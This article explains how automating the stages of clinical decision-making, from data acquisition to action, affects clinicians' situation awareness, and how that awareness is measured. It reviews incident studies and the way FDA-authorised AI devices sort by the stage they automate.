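# Automating the stages of clinical decision-making and its effect on clinicians' situation awareness

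## The four stages of information processing and the three levels of situation awareness

Automation means that a machine performs a function that a person would otherwise perform. Examples in medicine include software that sharpens brain scans, programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms, and implanted defibrillators, which detect lethal heart rhythms and deliver a shock without anyone's approval. These machines take over very different kinds of work from clinicians. They also leave clinicians with different things to keep track of, because someone still has to notice when a machine goes wrong and take over.

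Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, has two relevant models. One divides information processing into four stages, any of which a machine can take over. The other divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of a changing situation, into three levels. Both began outside medicine. Much of the thinking about how far to automate goes back to remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the idea of situation awareness comes from aviation.

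### Four stages of handling information

A person who acts on information senses it, interprets it, decides on a response and carries the response out. Clinicians rarely follow these steps in strict order (a doctor who suspects a clot in the lung will go back and look at the patient's legs), but a machine can take over each step separately. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) matched each human step with a class of machine function: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. They intended the model to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. They proposed judging each choice primarily by its effect on the people working with the machine, and secondarily by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.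 They also argued that automation doesn't simply replace people, because it changes what they do and can give them new coordination work.

The boundaries between the stages are easiest to see with one kind of data, such as the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Software that filters interference out of the tracing automates information acquisition, because it gives the doctor a cleaner tracing without interpreting it. Software that measures how long the electrical signal takes to spread through the heart's main pumping chambers automates information analysis. The measurement is new information that may point towards a diagnosis, but it isn't a diagnosis. Software that reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, automates decision selection, because it answers the clinical question. An implanted defibrillator also automates action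 implementation when it gives a shock.

A cardiologist who reads ECGs for other doctors often has to give them only a diagnosis, so software that supplies the diagnosis has completed the task. A diagnosis can therefore count as a decision, although some authors would classify it as analysis because they think the real decision is what to do about the disease.

A machine can automate some stages and skip others. Software can make a diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to the physician. In other cases, a physician makes the diagnosis unaided and types it into the record, and the computer responds with a standard set of treatments.

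### Levels within a stage, and degree of automation

At any stage, a machine can do more or less of the work and leave the person more or less say. The best-known scale for these levels of automation has ten steps and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), whose *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* dealt with vehicles and mechanical arms working under the sea. Low on the scale, the computer offers the operator a selection of options. Higher up, it picks an option and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it. At the top, it chooses and acts alone.

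Suppose the task is to adjust an infusion of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A low-level system displays three possible infusion rates and waits for the nurse to choose. A higher-level system displays one new rate and applies it in thirty seconds unless the nurse presses "cancel". A fully automatic system changes the rate itself. The difference between approving and vetoing matters when the nurse is busy with somebody else, because the dose stays the same if the system needs approval but changes if the nurse has only a veto.

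Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than he expected. A single scale of levels fits only cases where more automation leaves the person with less control. Noise-removal software for scans, for example, doesn't obviously take any control from the radiologist, so it has no natural place on the scale.

Researchers who want to compare whole systems therefore combine stages and levels into a degree of automation. It is a ranking, and it rests on three rules, each of which assumes that everything else about the two systems is equal:

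1. A higher level within the same stage counts as more automation. Software that applies a new infusion rate unless vetoed outranks software that only suggests the rate.
2. A later stage counts as more automation. Software that reports atrial fibrillation outranks software that measures the ECG, if both leave the doctor the same amount of say.
3. It follows that higher levels combined with more stages count as more automation. A pump that reads the blood pressure, picks a rate and sets it outranks a monitor that plots the pressure.

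The second rule is more a convention than an empirical finding. A later stage does not necessarily make up a larger share of the work. For example, interpreting a chest scan takes much longer than clicking on an order.

Some pairs of hospital devices cannot be ranked by how automated they are. For example, one program measures the share of blood the heart pumps out at each beat, with no human tracing or checking, which is a high level of automation at the analysis stage. Another lists five possible causes of a patient's breathlessness and leaves the doctor to choose among them or ignore them all, which is a low level of automation at the decision selection stage. The first program ranks higher by level, but the second ranks higher by stage because decision selection comes after analysis. Deciding which is more automated overall would require knowing how many levels of automation in analysis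 equal one step from analysis to decision selection. The ranking doesn't include that number, and it is doubtful that anybody could measure it.

### Three levels of situation awareness

The American engineer Mica Endsley published the usual definition of situation awareness in 1988. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reproduces it with its three levels marked. Level 1 is perception of what is present and happening in some region over some period. Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean. Level 3 is projection of their status into the near future.

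Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, applied the definition to incidents that German hospital staff had reported anonymously. For an anaesthetist, perception takes in the patient's appearance and speech, the monitors and charts, the surgical field and whatever colleagues mention. One report describes a patient who was moved after an uneventful operation without a monitor, because the operating theatre had no portable one and fetching one took time. The first systolic blood pressure that staff measured on arrival was 60 mmHg, about half the normal figure. The error was one of perception rather than judgement, because nobody had seen the pressure falling.

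Comprehension can fail while perception is intact. In another report, a nurse had prepared a syringe of clear fluid, with a label for remifentanil, a strong opioid, and an ampoule of the drug beside it. The anaesthetist connected the syringe. Over the next few minutes, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure climbed, and deepening the anaesthetic didn't help. The nurse then came back and asked whether the anaesthetist had added the remifentanil. The anaesthetist had seen the heart rate rise and treated it without grasping that the patient was getting no opioid. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to relying too much on how things normally are, though the two people had also clearly misunderstood each other.

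Projection means estimating how the patient's condition will change over the next minutes and hours. A patient who is bleeding steadily may keep a normal blood pressure for a while. An anaesthetist can know about the bleeding and understand why the pressure has held, yet still fail to foresee the collapse. Foreseeing it lets the anaesthetist call for blood and help while there is time for them to arrive.

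All of these are examples of awareness of the patient. A clinician who works with a machine also needs to know what it is doing now, why, and what it will do next. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* separates "taskwork" awareness, which at the bedside means awareness of the patient and the treatment, from "agent" awareness, which means awareness of the state of the AI system. A clinician can have one without the other. In one incident that Schulz and colleagues examined, a patient arrived in intensive care with several syringe pumps of a type that the staff there didn't know. One pump held a catecholamine, a drug of the same family as noradrenaline, and the patient accidentally received a large dose of it at once. Schulz and colleagues judged that the necessary information about rates, drug and indication was all available, but the staff member didn't correctly understand how the pump operated.

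### Suspected pneumonia, stage by stage

A man of seventy comes to an emergency department with fever and a cough. The doctor suspects pneumonia, an infection that inflames the lung.

To acquire information, the doctor asks about the illness, listens to the chest, checks breathing rate and blood oxygen, and orders an X-ray. A machine could pull the relevant history from the medical record, place last year's X-ray next to today's and sharpen both. The doctor would then no longer have to search the record, which is mostly a benefit. If the hospital also let software collect the symptoms, the doctor would no longer meet the patient at this stage. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 article, argues against this even for patients who look straightforward. What appears to be simple pneumonia may be the beginning of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries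 of the lung, and the early clues are often things a clinician sees or hears that never enter a database. Deciding that a case is simple is already a risky clinical decision. The article supports this with reasoning rather than an experiment, but the circularity it describes is real, because the hospital would have to make much of the diagnosis to know which patients could do without a doctor.

The next stage is interpretation, in which the doctor judges whether the X-ray shows inflammation and how sick the man is. Software could outline and measure the shadow on the film, then combine his age, breathing rate and blood pressure into a score for his risk of dying. The doctor would no longer go over the lungs region by region to judge the extent of the shadow, or weigh the signs of severity against each other. The doctor would still have to work out what the shadow is, since infection, fluid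 and tumours can all cause one.

If the machine also takes over the decision, it reports "pneumonia" and proposes an antibiotic and a hospital bed. The doctor no longer has to think of the alternatives, or of the finding that would tell them apart. How much of this thinking the machine replaces depends on the level of automation. A program that lists several possible diagnoses leaves the doctor to compare them, but the doctor no longer has to come up with them. The taxonomy behind *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a simulation experiment with thirty subjects, treats generating options and selecting one as two functions. The difference matters a lot in diagnosis, because a doctor who selects from a machine's list may never think of an embolism that isn't on it.

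The final stage is carrying out the decision. The doctor writes the order, the pharmacy supplies the drug and a nurse gives it. A machine could place the order as soon as the diagnosis is made, schedule the doses and run the infusion. The doctor would no longer have to type the prescription, a tedious task but also one of the last chances for someone to remember that the patient is allergic to penicillin.

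### The out-of-the-loop problem and what it predicts

After a machine has done the work for a while, the person in charge of it tends to be slow to notice a fault and poor at taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. According to a summary by MITRE, an American research organisation, they compared five levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person did everything. At the second, the system made suggestions, and the person decided and acted. At the third, the system decided and acted with the person's agreement, and at the fourth, it did so unless the person vetoed it. At the highest level, the person did nothing. After the expert system failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of awareness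 people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

There are several possible explanations. People watch a reliable machine less closely. Their minds may also drift, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) explores this possibility by reviewing research on automation and mind wandering. The machine may also give poor feedback about what it is doing, which the National Academies list as one of the causes. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause in their experiment was a shift from active to passive information processing.

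The noradrenaline infusion shows how that shift would work. A nurse who adjusts the rate by hand has to look at the blood pressure, judge why it has fallen, choose a new rate and check whether the pressure responds. Each adjustment tests the nurse's understanding of the patient, and after a few the nurse knows roughly what to expect. A nurse who watches a machine make the same adjustments can see the same numbers but does not have to predict the response, so a wrong expectation can go unnoticed. If the patient deteriorates, the machine raises the dose and the pressure stays flat. The decline then shows in the dose, but a nurse who is used to watching the pressure will look at the pressure first.

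Medical researchers have mostly borrowed this explanation without testing it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found only scattered discussion of out-of-the-loop problems among clinicians and no systematic prospective evaluation of them. The explanation's implications for clinical automation are therefore predictions.

Not all of them are gloomy. *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*, a 2024 review, makes the case that good decision support should improve awareness, by getting essential information to clinicians fast and with as little mental effort as possible. That sits awkwardly with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, on which mental effort is what keeps a person's picture of the situation up to date. The two are compatible if the effort of finding data differs from the effort of working out what the data mean. Clicking through four screens to find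 last week's potassium level teaches a doctor nothing about the patient. Working out why the potassium has risen does. On that reading the stages should have different effects:

| Stage automated | Awareness it should help | Awareness it should harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Perception, because the relevant data are quicker to find and easier to see | Perception of whatever the machine leaves out |
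| Information analysis | Comprehension, while the clinician still has to interpret the result | Perception of the raw data behind the result; projection, if the result describes a single moment |
| Decision selection | Perception of a finding that the machine points out | Comprehension and projection, because the clinician no longer builds the explanation |
| Action implementation | Perception of everything else, because hands and attention are free | Projection of the patient's response to treatment; awareness of what the machine is doing |

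The entry about single moments comes from an example in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025). Two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, can have the same measurements at a given moment. A model that uses only those measurements gives both the same prediction, although one is nearly ready to go home and the other will soon need intensive care. A clinician can tell them apart by following the trend, but not by relying on the score.

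The theory's boldest prediction is that clinicians lose situation awareness when automation moves from analysis to decision selection. Clinicians still have to put the information together when automation stops at analysis, but they can simply agree once it also selects a decision. Sokol and colleagues expect harm at this step because, in their view, most so-called decision support gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement. Their argument is not based on measurements of awareness. The level of automation should matter as well, with awareness falling more when the system acts unless the clinician vetoes it than when it must wait for approval. But approval protects awareness only if the clinician thinks before giving it, and a doctor who has approved two hundred correct suggestions in a row may approve the next one without thinking.

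Automating decisions could instead raise clinicians' awareness. A doctor with twenty patients at the end of a night shift may not be working out much of an explanation for any of them. If a machine proposes the diagnosis for the easy cases, the doctor has more attention for the rest, and perhaps enough left over to look properly at the easy ones as well. Whether automation raises or lowers awareness depends on what clinicians do with the attention they get back. This has to be tested, by measuring what they know about their patients with the machine running and then seeing how they cope when it is switched off.

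## How clinicians' situation awareness is measured and how it fails

Researchers cannot directly observe what a clinician knows about a patient, so they infer it from answers to questions, ratings, eye movements or mistakes, and these measures often disagree. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, pooled 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and counted 38 tools, 26 of which researchers had used on healthcare professionals. How often a tool is used is a poor guide to its quality. Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, assessed 15 instruments, most of them checklists for observers. They could not recommend any as the most suitable and concluded that all needed further testing.

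### Freezing the simulation

Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) has the most evidence behind it of any tool for measuring situation awareness. The researcher stops a simulation without warning, hides the screens, asks questions whose answers can be checked, and then resumes the simulation.

The questions follow the three levels of awareness. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, T. Endsley and Clark, 2025) gives examples from a flight simulator. A perception question asks whether a particular fuel pump is on. A comprehension question asks whether the tank is filling or emptying, which the participant can answer only by combining the states of several pumps. A projection question asks whether the tank will drop below its limit in the next thirty seconds. The bedside equivalents might be whether the noradrenaline is running,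 whether the patient is responding to it, and whether the blood pressure will still be adequate in five minutes.

Tests that question clinicians to measure their situation awareness are scored objectively, but very few people decide what a clinician ought to know and therefore what to ask. For *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness (SA)*, a 2025 study of nurses who sort patients by urgency, the researchers wrote 35 questions and dropped five after a pilot. Three experts, two of them emergency nurses, then rated the other 30 for relevance, and the researchers kept 27.

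Moens and colleagues recommend that the first freeze come no earlier than three minutes in, with later ones at random intervals of three to six minutes so that participants can't prepare by memorising the monitor. Each freeze should last two minutes at most, and researchers should report the three levels of awareness separately. Clinical studies often depart from this procedure. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness*, a 2026 pilot trial in simulated trauma care, froze the scenario at minutes 3, 7 and 11 and added 17 answers into a single total. *'Situation awareness' in midwifery practice*, a 2026 review, found that only two of six studies tried to measure awareness, and in one of them the researchers asked all the questions after the simulation had ended.

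These departures seem to matter. Across 152 studies in many fields, SAGAT detected a difference in awareness that the researchers expected in 85.5% of cases. Among the 64 studies that followed the procedure, the figure was 94%. Both figures are valid only if the expected differences existed, and studies in which SAGAT detected nothing may be less likely to be published. All the evidence that Moens and colleagues found for SAGAT's validity also comes from Endsley's own reviews, and other researchers have criticised her statistical methods for overstating how well the scores predict performance. However, the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different teams.

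Another weakness of SAGAT in clinical work is that it hides the screens, so a doctor has to remember the potassium level, whereas on the ward the doctor only has to know where to find it. Scores do not seem to depend on working memory, which answers part of this objection. The questions may also change what they measure, because a doctor who has just been asked about urine output will probably check it when the simulation restarts. SAGAT also cannot be used during a real cardiac arrest, because the team cannot pause treatment to answer questions.

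SAGAT scores are useful for comparing groups that answered the same questions, for example with and without a machine, but much less useful for deciding which level of awareness is weakest, because the questions for one level may be harder than those for another. In *An observational study using eye tracking to assess resident and senior anesthetists' situation awareness*, which used a simulated haemorrhage after childbirth, the anaesthetists answered 70.6% of perception questions correctly, 51.1% of comprehension questions and 72.3% of projection questions. If projection builds on comprehension, it makes little sense that they would foresee the patient's future better than they understood her present, so the comprehension questions were probably harder.

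### Self-ratings, eye movements and performance

Asking clinicians to rate their own awareness afterwards is much easier, because the usual questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, needs no freezes or special questions. But a nurse who hasn't noticed that an infusion has run out can't report missing it. Most studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between self-ratings and answers to direct questions. Self-ratings seem to track confidence and workload instead, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness more highly. *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)* (2008) found the same mismatch in motorists, who seemed not to know when their awareness had fallen short.

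Doctors' confidence in their own awareness is still worth measuring when a machine is involved. A doctor who has lost track of a patient will check before taking over if they realize it, but may not if they feel confident.

Observers can rate awareness from behaviour, such as how often an anaesthetist scans the monitor or voices a concern. Unlike SAGAT, this method can be used with video of real operations. But raters tend to agree less about awareness than about skills such as communication, presumably because they can hear communication but have to infer awareness.

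Eye tracking records where clinicians look and for how long, without self-report or interruption. This is at most evidence of perception, since people can look straight at a number without taking it in. Moens and colleagues describe a review in which only four of the ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation with any measure of gaze. In the haemorrhage study, experts' gaze rested longer on the blood loss than novices' did (865 milliseconds on average against 717), but their SAGAT scores were not significantly higher. The longer looks might reflect better priorities that SAGAT's questions did not detect, or they might have made no difference to what the experts knew.

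Combining several kinds of sensor does not yet measure situation awareness well. Smith and colleagues fitted 31 volunteers, none recruited as clinicians, with six kinds of sensor, including eye trackers and electrodes for brain activity, and tried to predict SAGAT-style scores that they had not used to build their models. The models accounted for 36% of the variation in total scores, 26% in projection, 14% in perception and none in comprehension. This is a problem for research on automation because comprehension is one of the things clinicians are expected to lose when a machine makes the decision for them.

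The remaining shortcut is to infer awareness from performance. In *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies*, which compared ordinary monitors with avatar displays, teams that performed better spent less time looking. The researchers treated gaze and performance together as indirect signs of awareness. But a team might look less because it grasped the situation quickly or because it stopped paying attention, and here only performance distinguishes the two. If the better teams had looked more, that could easily have been interpreted as awareness too. Moens and colleagues reject performance as a stand-in for awareness. A team can do well because a colleague stepped in or the protocol happened to fit, and a doctor who fully understands the situation can still fail to intubate the patient.

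### Reading awareness back from incidents

Incident reports have the advantage of describing real patients. Researchers can sort them using Endsley's taxonomy of awareness errors, which lists the ways each level of awareness can fail. The examples here are invented, and all concern a patient bleeding into a drain after an operation.

| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Data not available | The drain has no scale, so nobody can read the volume |
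| Perception | Data hard to detect | The drain hangs under a blanket |
| Perception | Failure to observe | The drain is in plain view, but the nurse is on the telephone |
| Perception | Misperception | The nurse reads 800 ml as 300 ml |
| Perception | Memory loss | The nurse reads 800 ml and has forgotten it when the surgeon calls |
| Comprehension | Missing or incomplete mental model | A new nurse doesn't know that a full drain and a fast pulse suggest bleeding |
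| Comprehension | Wrong mental model | The nurse puts the fast pulse down to pain |
| Comprehension | Over-reliance on default values | The nurse assumes the volume is normal because it usually is |
| Projection | Missing or incomplete mental model | The nurse recognises the bleeding but doesn't know that the blood pressure can hold up and then collapse |
| Projection | Over-projection of current trends | The nurse expects the bleeding to stay slow |

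Schulz and colleagues applied this taxonomy to 200 reports from the German incident reporting system for anaesthesia, dating from April to November 2013. They went through 248 reports in order to find 200 that concerned an individual hospital patient in anaesthesia or critical care. Two experts independently identified the critical action or failure to act in each report, then decided whether poor awareness was associated with it and, if so, at which level.

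Of the 200 reports studied, 163 (81.5%) involved awareness errors. Of all 200, 38.0% involved perception errors, 31.5% comprehension errors and 12.0% projection errors.

In one case, a nurse had programmed two syringe pumps the wrong way round, so the pump set up for propofol, an anaesthetic, held remifentanil, and vice versa. The remifentanil therefore ran too slowly. The staff kept finding propofol in the remifentanil line, and after hours at a supposedly high rate they were still on the first syringe of remifentanil. Eventually somebody noticed "propofol" in small print on the display of a pump whose syringe was labelled remifentanil. Schulz and colleagues classed this as a perception error because the display was hard to read. It was arguably also a comprehension error, since the staff had noticed both earlier signs but for some time didn't work out what they meant.

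Another patient needed emergency surgery and could give no medical history. The anaesthetist saw an old tracheostomy scar, a sign that the windpipe might be hard to intubate, but went ahead under time pressure without calling the hospital that had sent the patient. The anaesthetist tried two sizes of tube and could not insert either, and a mask over the larynx leaked. A second physician finally intubated the patient. Schulz and colleagues classed this as a projection error because the anaesthetist had not foreseen the difficulty. They also noted that the anaesthetist had not looked for more information, which sounds like a perception error.

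The two experts had similar trouble. They agreed in 90% of cases on whether there was an awareness error, a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction is large here because awareness errors were so common that two people guessing at the experts' rates would have agreed about two thirds of the time. The experts agreed on the level of the error in 66.9% of cases, a kappa of 0.48. They reassessed the disputed cases separately, and three of the researchers settled any that remained by discussion. The overall figure is therefore a fairly reliable description of these reports, but the split between levels is much less reliable.

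A coding rule also raised the share of errors classed as perception errors. When several errors were linked, the experts recorded only the most basic one. For example, if nobody attached an oxygen sensor and the doctor therefore didn't realise that the patient's oxygen was falling, the experts recorded only a perception error. The 12.0% for projection is the share of cases in which projection failed without a more basic error causing it, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians failed to anticipate problems.

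These figures don't show how often awareness errors happen in hospitals. Staff choose what to report, and they are less likely to report severe complications that might end in court. Some hospitals don't release their cases, and the people who run the system delete details to protect anonymity. Nobody knows how many operations the 200 reports came from. There is also no comparison group of operations that went well. Clinicians may often miss or misunderstand something during those operations too, and without knowing how often, one can't tell whether poor awareness makes an incident more likely.

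Two other papers treat numbers like these less carefully. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* claims that up to 80% of adverse events in anaesthesia result from a lack of situation awareness, and *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* attributes about 80% of treatment errors in intensive care and during operations to the same cause. Even if four in five incidents involve an awareness error, better awareness might not have prevented them.

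Schulz and colleagues also looked for a link between awareness errors and the involvement of a medical device, and found none. They don't give the figures, and a medical device isn't necessarily automated, so this is weak evidence for or against an effect of automation.

### The circularity problem

Inferring awareness from mistakes has a more basic problem than missing data, which is that the reasoning can be circular. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description of something that happens between people and their surroundings, but warned against treating it as a cause. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, describes the circular argument, in which an operator's loss of awareness is attributed to complacency and then used as evidence that the operator was complacent.

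Research on clinicians who accept wrong advice from a machine risks the same circular reasoning. Suppose a hundred doctors look at a chest X-ray that shows a tumour, but the software reports pneumonia. Forty doctors accept the report and sixty reject it. A researcher who scores every acceptance as a loss of awareness will find that all forty had lost awareness and none of the sixty had. This perfect correlation doesn't explain why the forty accepted the report, because the researcher has counted the same event twice.

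The solution is to measure awareness separately. The researcher could hide the film after the software reports but before the doctors answer, and ask each of them to describe the shadow. Suppose 24 of the 40 doctors who go on to accept the wrong diagnosis can't describe the shadow properly, and neither can 36 of the 60 who reject it. The proportion is 60% in both groups, so awareness of the shadow doesn't explain who accepted the wrong diagnosis. The other 16 doctors who accepted it had described the shadow correctly but deferred to the software, so making the shadow easier to see probably wouldn't help them.

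In studies of diagnostic software, questions about doctors' situation awareness must cover the evidence and not the diagnosis, because the diagnosis is the decision under study. An anaesthetist can understand that a patient is bleeding and still choose the wrong treatment, so comprehension and decision are fairly easy to measure separately. They are harder to separate for a doctor whose whole task is to name the disease, because understanding the case and making the decision are then nearly the same.

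SAGAT mostly avoids this circularity because participants answer its questions before the outcome, so their answers can turn out to be unrelated to it. Moens and colleagues report a review in which SAGAT scores did not significantly predict athletes' performance. That result is disappointing for SAGAT but reassuring for the concept of situation awareness, because it suggests that the scores are not just another measure of performance.

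Even measuring awareness separately doesn't show why it was poor. In *Situational Awareness in the Context of Clinical Practice*, Feller, Feller and colleagues (2023) regard awareness as a label for a state of knowledge. In their view, the fault lies in the attention, memory or reasoning that produced that state, so "impaired awareness" can't explain a clinical failure.

Dekker's main worry is blame, because in hindsight anyone can find a fact that a clinician didn't know and call the gap a loss of awareness. He imagines a lawyer doing this to a doctor in court, citing an anaesthesia article that calls accurate awareness integral to good performance. Schulz and colleagues share some of this concern and insist that investigators look at what information people had and the conditions they worked under. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, argues that systems, not individuals,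 lose awareness. The swapped pumps fit this view quite well, because the label and the display together contained everything anyone needed to know, but the small print kept people from combining the information. However, SAGAT questions can only be put to individuals, and Moens and colleagues found few tools for measuring a system's awareness.

### A radiologist and a still image

Much of the research on medical AI concerns radiologists, and it isn't clear that a radiologist reading a mammogram has situation awareness as Endsley defines it. Her definition concerns a situation that unfolds over time, and a mammogram doesn't change while the radiologist reads it.

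The lower two levels of situation awareness, perception and comprehension, apply fairly well to radiology. A radiologist has to see a shadow and work out what it is. According to Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, most errors in interpreting images are errors of perception, which were also the largest group in the German incident reports. Projection applies poorly because, although a radiologist may well predict how a tumour will grow, the image will not change in the next few minutes.

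A CT scan is as static as a mammogram, and the movement in reading it comes from the radiologist scrolling through the slices. *Temporal Characteristics of Radiologists' and Novices' Lesion Detection in Viewing Medical Images* describes how radiologists scroll quickly through a stack, then slow down or reverse when something looks suspicious. They have to keep track of where they have been and what they have seen.

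Situation awareness is easier to measure separately from task performance in anaesthesia than in mammography. A researcher can freeze a simulated operation, hide the monitor and ask the anaesthetist for the patient's blood pressure, and the answer is separate from the anaesthetist's next action. Asking a radiologist whether a hidden mammogram showed a lump only repeats the radiologist's task, so describing a missed lump as a loss of situation awareness adds no information. Studies of image reading usually measure something other than situation awareness. For example, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, compared radiologists' performance and eye movements with and without AI support.

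When a radiologist reads a still image, "awareness of the evidence" is a more accurate term than "situation awareness". It covers which regions the radiologist has examined, which findings are present, and which of them count against the favoured diagnosis. A machine can plausibly reduce this awareness by drawing attention to one spot or offering a conclusion too early. Situation awareness in the usual sense applies when the patient's state is changing, as when a radiologist guides a catheter through an artery on live X-ray. It also applies in a limited form when the radiologist has to keep track of the software, for instance whether it has finished processing the scan.

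### Enough awareness, and whose

Being aware of more is not always better, because attention is limited. Feller and colleagues list information overload among the things that damage situation awareness. An intensive care nurse who tried to keep every number on every screen in mind would have less attention left for a patient who was turning grey. The best awareness is knowledge of what matters for the task, which may be a small part of the available information.

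This complicates any test of automation. Suppose a machine adjusts the noradrenaline and the nurse stops following the dose. A SAGAT question about the dose will show a loss of awareness. If the machine is reliable and the nurse spends the time noticing that another patient is confused, the change may be better overall. But nobody knows in advance when the machine will fail, and the nurse will then need to know the dose, its recent trend and the reason for it. A nurse needs to know less to supervise the machine than to take over from it. A fair test would include questions for both tasks and report the scores separately, because automation could leave the supervision score unchanged while sharply lowering the takeover score.

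What a clinician needs to be aware of also depends on their job. In the definition that Schulz and colleagues use, team awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness their responsibilities require. The surgeon doesn't need to know the ventilator settings if the anaesthetist does. But everyone has to know some things, such as that the patient is bleeding. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) call this overlap shared awareness in *From 911 to Hospital*, an interview study with 25 American emergency clinicians. They point out that team members can see the same signs but understand them differently, and may not notice the disagreement until their actions clash.

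According to *Shared Situational Awareness within the Hospital Emergency Context*, SAGAT is also the most common way to measure shared situation awareness. Researchers often combine the team members' individual scores, which can mislead. If a doctor and a nurse each answer half the questions correctly, they may know the same half, so that neither knows the rest, or they may know different halves, so that together they have all the information the team needs, provided they talk to each other.

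## Sorting medical devices by the stage they automate

A machine's effect on awareness may depend on the stage it takes over, so it matters which stages real devices automate. The first researchers to count them found 49 devices that used machine learning (software that learns from data) and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved up to February 2020. Four only acquired information, 14 went as far as analysing it, 29 supplied a decision and two carried one out.

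The count of 29 devices that automate decisions depends on treating a diagnosis as a decision. Researchers who treat diagnosis as analysis would classify most of those devices as automating analysis instead. The distinction matters because theory predicts that clinicians lose situation awareness when a machine moves from analysis to decisions.

### How the coders sorted 49 devices

The FDA's databases did not allow a direct search for machine learning, so the researchers searched the internet for candidate devices. They found 137 and kept 49, which had 59 approvals in total. They may have missed some, since nearly a third of the approvals they kept did not describe any machine learning. Of the 49 devices, 42 worked on images and seven on signals such as ECGs, so the count covers radiology software far better than monitors and pumps.

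Two coders read each manufacturer's stated purpose for its device, then assigned the device to the highest stage it reached in Parasuraman and colleagues' model. An acquisition device could sort or sharpen data but had to leave them in raw form. A device reached decision selection if it supplied the outcome of the clinical task, so software that measured a tumour and then classified it as malignant would count only under decision selection.

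SubtleMR, one of the four acquisition devices, removes noise from MRI scans of the head, neck, spine and knee, then sends the cleaned images back to the hospital's archive. The other three also improve scans, and none of the four collects data itself.

Icobrain automates analysis by measuring the volume of brain structures. These measurements can help a doctor assess dementia or a head injury, but the doctor still has to make the diagnosis.

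Profound AI marks features that suggest cancer on digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images in layers. The radiologist sees the marks while reading the scan and can confirm or dismiss each one. The coders classified this kind of device as decision selection because they considered a mark to be a judgement that cancer may be present.

FluoroShield automates the action stage during fluoroscopy, which is live X-ray imaging. It moves the X-ray machine's shutters so that only the region of interest is imaged continuously, while the wider picture refreshes once or twice a second. This reduces the radiation that the patient and staff receive.

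### Who has to confirm the output

The coders also sorted the devices into three classes of autonomy. An assistive device works on the same task as the clinician, who must confirm its output before it counts. A device that provides autonomous information produces a separate result, such as a measurement, which the clinician can use without redoing it. A device that provides an autonomous decision answers the clinical question itself, and the clinician or the device can then act on the answer. The coders found 23 assistive devices, 12 that provided autonomous information and 14 that provided autonomous decisions.

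A device's level of autonomy often does not match the stage it automates. All the devices that marked suspicious features were assistive, as were five of the six that reported whether a patient had a disease, although all of these devices had reached the decision selection stage. SubtleMR automates the earliest stage, but it counts as more autonomous than Profound AI because nobody has to approve the cleaned scan. A radiologist could not easily check that scan without going back to the noisy version.

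The sixth disease-reporting device was IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A clinic without an eye specialist can use its result to decide whom to refer. Most of the other autonomous decisions came from triage software, which moves urgent scans up the reading list.

Whether a device counts as assistive depends largely on the wording of its approval. One approval makes all automatically scored events "subject to verification by a qualified clinician". Such wording may exist for legal reasons, and it does not show how reliable the device is or how carefully anyone checks its output. The FDA often has little evidence about how carefully the output is checked. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a review of devices authorised up to June 2024, found testing with a human in the loop for only 56 of the 717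 radiology devices that had documents to examine.

Radiologists who use a cancer-detection program still look for cancer themselves, but they now have to check the program's output as well. They may do this by agreeing with the program, which is how automation bias arises.

### The FDA's list in 2026

The 49 devices are now a small and rather old sample. The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI. Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 entries up to 29 June 2026 in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. New versions of a product can appear as separate entries, and merging them leaves about 1,195 devices. The FDA authorised 18 entries in 2016, 335 in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026. The list had 1,247 entries in July 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

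FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* leaves out authorised devices whose summaries have not yet been published. The agency finds devices mainly by searching its published summaries for AI-related terms.

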